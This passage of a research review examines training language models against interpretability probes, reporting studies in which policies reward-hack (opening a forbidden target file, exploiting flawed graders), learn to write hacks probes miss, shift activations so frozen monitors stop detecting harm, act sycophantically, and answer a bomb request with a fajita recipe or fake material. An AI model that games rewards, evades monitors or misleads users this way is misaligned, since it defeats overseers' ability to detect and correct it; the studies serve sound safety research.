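In December 2025, the same team had reported much better results from an earlier version of the programming experiment. A probe penalty eliminated hacking in all three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, one of three runs ended in hacking. So random mistakes aren't always better than a real detector's mistakes. The team suggested that the probe might have been responding to early signs of hacking.

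The later study had more runs and trained for twice as long, but the probes' training data is probably the more important difference. The earlier probe learned from examples of hacking in programming tasks, while the later study's main probe learned from unrelated deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three of their own runs, it again suppressed hacking, both in repeats of those runs and in seven others.

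In those seven other runs, however, the probe scored the same text 0.32 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it used the trained policy's activations instead of the original model's. The policy behaved well, but the probe had become less able to detect a hack. The same problem may have gone unnoticed in the earlier success.

These falls count against the argument that an ordinary reward penalty is safe for probes. That argument relies on reinforcement learning omitting the gradient term that would directly change a probe's reading of a given reply.

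Wong and colleagues found that the activations shifted anyway. In runs with a probe penalty that ended in hacking, the policy first learned to write hacks that the probe would have missed even with the original model's activations. Once hacking was common, the probe's readings of the same text also began to fall. Across the runs with the main probe, they fell by an average of 0.24, and the change was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and one nearby layer. Runs with screening showed no such fall, although some also ended in hacking, so hacking alone doesn't seem to explain it.

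The derivation is still correct, because it rules out only direct pressure, but updating the weights had side effects large enough to matter. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model would avoid them.

In one run, the policy never hacked, but the activations shifted significantly. The probe had a low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of the replies, all wrongly. By the end of training, it flagged almost none. This made it more accurate on the policy's honest replies, but its detection rate on a separate set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who watched only the policy's conduct would have missed this drop and considered the run a complete success.

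Sending gradients through the probe still appears considerably riskier than using its score in the reward. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared the two approaches. With a linear probe's score in the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the policies passed more held-out tests without hacking than policies trained with no detector. A more elaborate detector did equally well. With the detectors in the loss instead, the best versions kept hacking low for roughly 300 steps, but every run eventually failed except two of the three that used one version of the elaborate detector. By step 720, none of the detectors used in the loss could flag sample hacks at their original thresholds, even in runs where the policy still behaved well.

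### Improved designs in medicine and biography

Wong and colleagues used what they learned from the programming task to design detectors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some of the hardest prompts with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and switched from penalties to screening when the detector was a probe.

In the medical task, the basic probe did not reduce hacking, while the improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of policies trained on a reward without the flaw. Accuracy on questions without a patient's guess fell by 1.2 points. The basic judge reduced hacking somewhat, and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

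The improved medical probe was no more accurate than the basic one, classifying 61% of test replies correctly compared with 62%. Lowering the threshold raised the detection rate from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of honest replies flagged from 10% to 48%. That makes the detector too unreliable to show that any particular reply is dishonest. It still worked in training because wrongly flagged replies were only discarded, and the policy could generate more.

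The biography results were more mixed. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Reward without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Flawed reward, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Flawed reward, basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Flawed reward, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Flawed reward, basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
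| Flawed reward, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge stopped hacking completely, a reduction of 86.2 percentage points. The policy also wrote more accurate biographies than before training, but not nearly as accurate as those from a policy trained on the corrected reward. For a developer who knows about the flaw, correcting the reward is better than adding a detector.

The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It had detected 68% of the hacks in its test data but detected only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Easier prompts and screening, which had helped in the medical task, made the biography probe slightly less effective.

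## Whether the detected property can still be read after training

When a probe stops detecting a property after training, the property may still be present in the activations in a slightly different form that a new probe can find. Developers lose the ability to monitor a layer for the property only if no probe can recover it from that layer.

### A broken probe and a missing property

Suppose a probe flags any text with a reading above 0. Before training, harmful texts read about +2 and harmless ones about −2. Training then lowers every reading by 3, to about −1 and −5. The probe now flags nothing, but it still ranks every harmful text above every harmless one, so moving the cutoff to −3 separates the two groups again. The probe's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) depends only on this ranking, so it stays at 1 even though accuracy at the original cutoff falls sharply.

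*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes something similar in models that learned to bluff during reinforcement learning. A frozen probe classified a problem as having a derivable answer if its reading was above 0. At the end of ten of the runs that collapsed, the average reading was between +22 and +27 for problems with a derivable answer and between +2 and +13 for the others. With the original cutoff, the probe would have classified most problems in both groups as having derivable answers, but the two groups' average readings were still far apart.

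If the property moves to a different direction in the activations, a new cutoff isn't enough, and developers have to fit a new probe. Fel and colleagues sort the possible checks into five levels, by how much of the original probe has to change:

| Level | Check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new non-linear probe at the same layer |
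| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output |

A failure at level 1 alone is a maintenance problem. If levels 2 and 3 also fail, developers can probably no longer read the property from that layer, though they might be able to read it from another. Success at level 5 is weak evidence about the trained model's internals, because the separate model is what recognises the property. Nobody can try every non-linear probe, so a successful refit is stronger evidence than a failed one.

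An experiment with an image classifier shows why level 3 matters. Fel and colleagues trained the classifier to tell land birds from water birds, and used LEACE to remove linearly readable information about the background at a middle layer. At that layer, the original linear probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but non-linear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again two layers later. A developer who had tried only linear probes at the middle layer would have concluded that the information was gone, even though the rest of the network could still use it.

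Probes also deteriorate when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), GRPO training on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes refitted during training fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Researchers who train against a probe need a comparison run that leaves the probe out of training, or they may mistake ordinary drift for an effect of training against it.

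### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025) made such comparisons in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma 3 1B, a very small model without alignment training, respond to toxic internet comments. They then labelled the replies with a text classifier and trained each probe on 500 of them.

In the DPO version, the model wrote five replies to each comment. The reply with the lowest probe reading became "chosen" and the one with the highest became "rejected". A comparison run used the text classifier to pick the pairs instead. The last three columns give AUROC after training for the probes used in training, for probes that Wehner and Fritz had kept out of it, and for newly fitted ones:

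| Who picked the DPO pairs | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model's rate was 23%, so all three runs reduced toxicity. Surprisingly, the probes degraded most in the run that didn't use them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model needs to keep the features a probe reads in order to learn which replies the probe preferred. They did not test this, and there was only one run per condition. The new probes' 0.770 also looks odd, because a probe fitted to the trained model should normally do at least as well as an old one. Part of the reason may be that successful training leaves fewer toxic replies to learn from. At a rate of 11%, a sample of 500 replies would contain about 55 toxic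 ones.

The other version used supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might do with unfiltered data from social media. It added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the ordinary loss, and gradients passed through the probe:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{toxic}}$$

| Penalty | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
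|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes, in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The probes kept most of their accuracy, but the penalty had little effect. On 100 test prompts, the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. In a separate test with ten probes, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the rate only from 37% to 34%. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered all the readings without changing their order, as in the example with the cutoff. Using ten probes made no clear difference here, and they conclude that a developer who can refit probes has little need for several.

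### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Lena Libon and colleagues, made probes the only source of alignment training, apart from a KL penalty to preserve general abilities. For each token of the model's reply, the loss was

$$\max(0,\; 1 + z)$$

where $z$ is the probe's reading and positive values mean harmful. A reading of +2 costs 3 points, and anything at or below −1 costs nothing. Gradients passed through the probe into the model. The team compared frozen probes with probes that they updated after every training step, by running the same labelled texts through the current model and adjusting the probe to fit.

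The starting models had no working habit of refusing. One was Mistral 7B, which never had safety training, and the other was a Llama 3 8B from which the team had removed the ability to refuse. The table gives average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, on direct requests that training had not used:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
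| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Updated set of 16 non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the models kept complying. The activations for harmful and harmless texts had both shifted to the harmless side of the fixed boundary but remained separate from each other. Updated probes rotated by up to 90 degrees to follow the changing activations, so a simple shift was no longer enough to minimise the loss. Refitting the probe from scratch after each step worked about as well as adjusting it.

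New linear probes still detected harmfulness in all the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. This includes the models trained on frozen probes, which had evaded only the original probe. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, the share of answers under pressure that agreed with the model's stated beliefs rose from 47% to 63% with one updated linear probe, and to 75% with a set of them. New probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99.

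Those tests mostly ran fixed, labelled texts through the trained models. They show that a model still represents harmful text differently from harmless text when reading it, but not that a probe would detect the same model writing something harmful in a new way.

### Whether a recipe is the intended answer

At the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected, at most 1% of the trained models' replies were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model defined a "bomb" in cooking as an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were disrupted text, especially from Mistral, and some looked like the requested material but contained nothing usable.

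A developer who only wants to keep dangerous instructions from users could call this a success. The model was trained to produce activations that look harmless, and it does so when it writes a recipe. But a user who gets a refusal knows that the model will not help, while one who gets a recipe has to guess whether it misunderstood. A fake version of the requested material is worse, because it misleads the user about what the model has done. Few developers would choose either as the standard response, and Libon and colleagues list these replies as a limitation of their method.

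The recipe is also weak evidence of what changed inside the model. In one such reply, a newly fitted probe gave its highest readings on the word "bomb". The model may still have recognised the request as dangerous, or the probe may have reacted only to the word.

The change was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the trained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised one model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3, which has conventional safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The honesty results were better in one respect, since the model gave coherent replies that challenged false premises instead of changing the subject.

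### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel and colleagues call their approach Mechanistic Shaping. It uses one penalty to stop a model expressing a concept and another to stop it relying on one. The expression penalty adds up a cost over the tokens of a reply:

$$\omega_{\text{expression}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1} \rho(z_t)\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the probe's reading at token $t$, $\rho$ turns it into a cost that is never negative, and $\gamma$ can make later tokens count for less. The reliance penalty squares an attribution, which estimates how much the concept contributed to the model's output. In the version that worked best for language models, it is

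$$\omega_{\text{reliance}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle \, \langle z, v\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

where $v$ is the concept's direction and $s$ is the output in question, such as how strongly a policy prefers one reply to another. The first factor measures how much $s$ changes when the activations $z$ move along $v$, and the second measures how strongly the concept is present. If the concept's strength is 2 and $s$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of it, the attribution is 1 and so is the penalty. The penalty falls to zero if $s$ stops depending on the concept, even if the concept's strength is still 2.

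It also falls to zero if the model stops representing the concept. In the bird classifier, the background predicted the type of bird perfectly in training, and the team penalised reliance on it at the last layer. This raised accuracy on the hardest group of test images from 52% to between 93% and 98%, depending on the attribution used. Some versions left the original background probe almost perfect, but the most accurate ones brought it close to chance, and new non-linear probes failed too. The team could no longer monitor that layer for the background, but for a good reason, since the final classification could no longer use it. The failure of a refitted probe is therefore alarming only if the unwanted behaviour continues.

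The team used the reliance penalty against sycophancy, which they measured by how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. DPO training makes the open model OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic, although a judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training replies. Removing suspicious examples hardly reduced this effect, but the reliance penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved the gains on benchmarks. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

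In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original sycophancy direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the test examples perfectly. The test was easy because every reply came from a short list of templates, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement that the model stands by its answer, and a probe only had to distinguish apologetic from firm wording.

### Reward hacking with and without gradients

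Fel and colleagues used the expression penalty against reward hacking. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, and the prompt told it not to open a file in the environment that contained the target. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated opening the file, and the share of honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%.

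However, avoiding the penalty by behaving honestly was easier than it would be in most real tasks. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the target was always the lowest number in it. A policy could learn to give that number without opening the file, and the team counted this as honest.

The original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on permitted and prohibited actions, started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57, barely above chance, when gradients passed through the probe's score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when the score served only as part of the reward. New linear probes reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. Balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, so part of the fall to 0.57 may reflect a shift in scores that a new cutoff would correct. The smaller fall without gradients fits the drift that Wong and colleagues found under reward penalties.

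The policies also behaved better on chess puzzles they had not trained on, where another prohibited file contained the best move. They opened it in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model. Policies whose penalty came from a frozen model solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, and those whose penalty came from their own activations solved 48% to 60%. But the frozen model had 35 billion parameters, so its size may explain some of the advantage.

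### The disagreement over harmlessness

Fel and colleagues then repeated Libon and colleagues' harmlessness experiment with the same two kinds of model. They got their best overall results from a frozen copy of the starting model, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that frozen probes fail.

Libon and colleagues froze the probe but let the model it read change, with gradients passing through the probe, so training could lower the reading by shifting the activations. Fel and colleagues also froze the model that produced the activations and used the reading as a reward, as Prasad and colleagues had done for hallucinations. The policy could then change its reward only by writing different text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen copy for the same reason when training a model to write tasks.

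The table gives Fel and colleagues' results, with Mistral first and Llama second in each cell. "Direction" means the difference between average activations for harmful and safe texts. None of the prompts in the table influenced the choice of checkpoint.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
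| Updated probe, with gradients | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Updated direction on the policy, as a reward | 0.01 / 0.02 | 72% / 73% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Direction on a frozen copy, as a reward | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The last two rows are very similar, although one direction was updated throughout and the other never changed. Whether gradients passed through the reading mattered more. When the team used an ordinary probe's reading as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When gradients passed through, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the team kept refitting the training probe, but new linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86.

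The harmfulness comparison is less decisive than it appears in the table. Fel and colleagues tested the single linear probe with gradients, not the set of 16 non-linear probes that had worked best for Libon and colleagues. They also tried more combinations of settings for their own method and ran each only once. And they considered only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of one set of safe prompts, which the original study did not require. Without that rule, their runs with the updated probe reached a harmfulness of 0.05 to 0.07, but the resulting models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts.

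That last figure is hard to reconcile with Libon and colleagues' report that their models refused at most 6% of safe prompts. The two teams examined different checkpoints, and they may also have counted differently, since a disrupted reply to a safe question is neither a refusal nor an answer.

Training with the frozen copy also left more safe prompts unanswered. On Mistral, the trained model failed to answer a third of the unfamiliar safe prompts, compared with 9% before training. After much longer training, the original probe still worked and harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but replies to harmful requests had turned into long moralising speeches or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. Freezing the copy protected the probe, but the models still learned to exploit it by changing the text they wrote.

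All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The models had 1 billion parameters in Wehner and Fritz, 7 to 14 billion in Libon and colleagues, and up to 32 billion in Fel and colleagues for sycophancy, but only 7 to 9 billion for reward hacking and harmlessness. Fel and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.

The teams' interests differ too. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which gains if training on interpretability looks safe. Libon and colleagues work at European research institutes, with grants from public bodies and from foundations concerned with AI risk, but they have an academic stake in their own method. Libon commented on Fel and colleagues' manuscript before it appeared, so Fel's team is less likely to have seriously misunderstood her team's method. Both teams reported results that count against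 their own approach, but a replication by a group that developed neither approach would be useful.

### What makes a held-out check independent

A held-out probe is an independent check only if it doesn't share the training probe's mistakes or fail along with it.

Wehner and Fritz trained their held-out probes on different replies from those used for their training probes. The ten probes they compared pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical. But the training and held-out probes used the same layer and the same text classifier's labels. If the classifier missed sarcastic insults, every probe would tend to miss them too. The classifier was also used to measure the final toxicity rates, which favours the DPO run that used it to choose the pairs.

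Training against a probe at one layer may also cause probes at other layers to fail. Fel and colleagues trained against a probe at layer 19, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradients had passed back through those layers. The layer 12 probe would therefore have lost accuracy even if it had been held out as a check.

Libon and colleagues fitted their new probes to the same labelled texts as the probes used in training. This is a sensible way to check whether the activations still contain the information, but it is not an independent audit. They also tested the new probes on texts from other sources, including one unrelated to training or evaluation, where the AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.93 and 0.99.

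The simplest and most independent check in these studies was in the number game, where a program could record whether the policy had opened the prohibited file. That record didn't depend on any probe, layer or labeller, and no change in the activations could alter it.

### Why refitting needs labelled examples

A new probe has to be trained on examples with and without the bad behaviour. Libon and colleagues used 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts from an existing dataset. Harmful text is easy to label because people can read a reply and judge it.

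To test whether a probe catches a trained model's own lies, developers need examples of that model lying. These are harder to find the better the training has worked. Collecting 750 lies means checking about 75,000 replies if the model lies in 1% of them, and about 750,000 if it lies in 0.1%.

The labels also have to be right. Suppose reviewers recognise 600 of the 750 lies and mark the other 150 as honest. The new probe will learn to treat lies of that kind as honest, and a test based on the same reviewers' labels won't reveal the error. The refit could therefore look successful even though the probe misses the lies that matter most.

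Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They consider several workarounds and find them useful but insufficient.

One workaround is to instruct a model to lie, which makes the labels nearly certain. Libon and colleagues trained their dishonesty probes on such lies. A probe fitted to the original Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies, but only 0.73 on lies told under pressure, without an instruction to deceive. New probes fitted after the model's training reached 0.69 to 0.72 on the lies told under pressure. Training therefore only slightly reduced the probes' ability to detect these lies, which was already weak.
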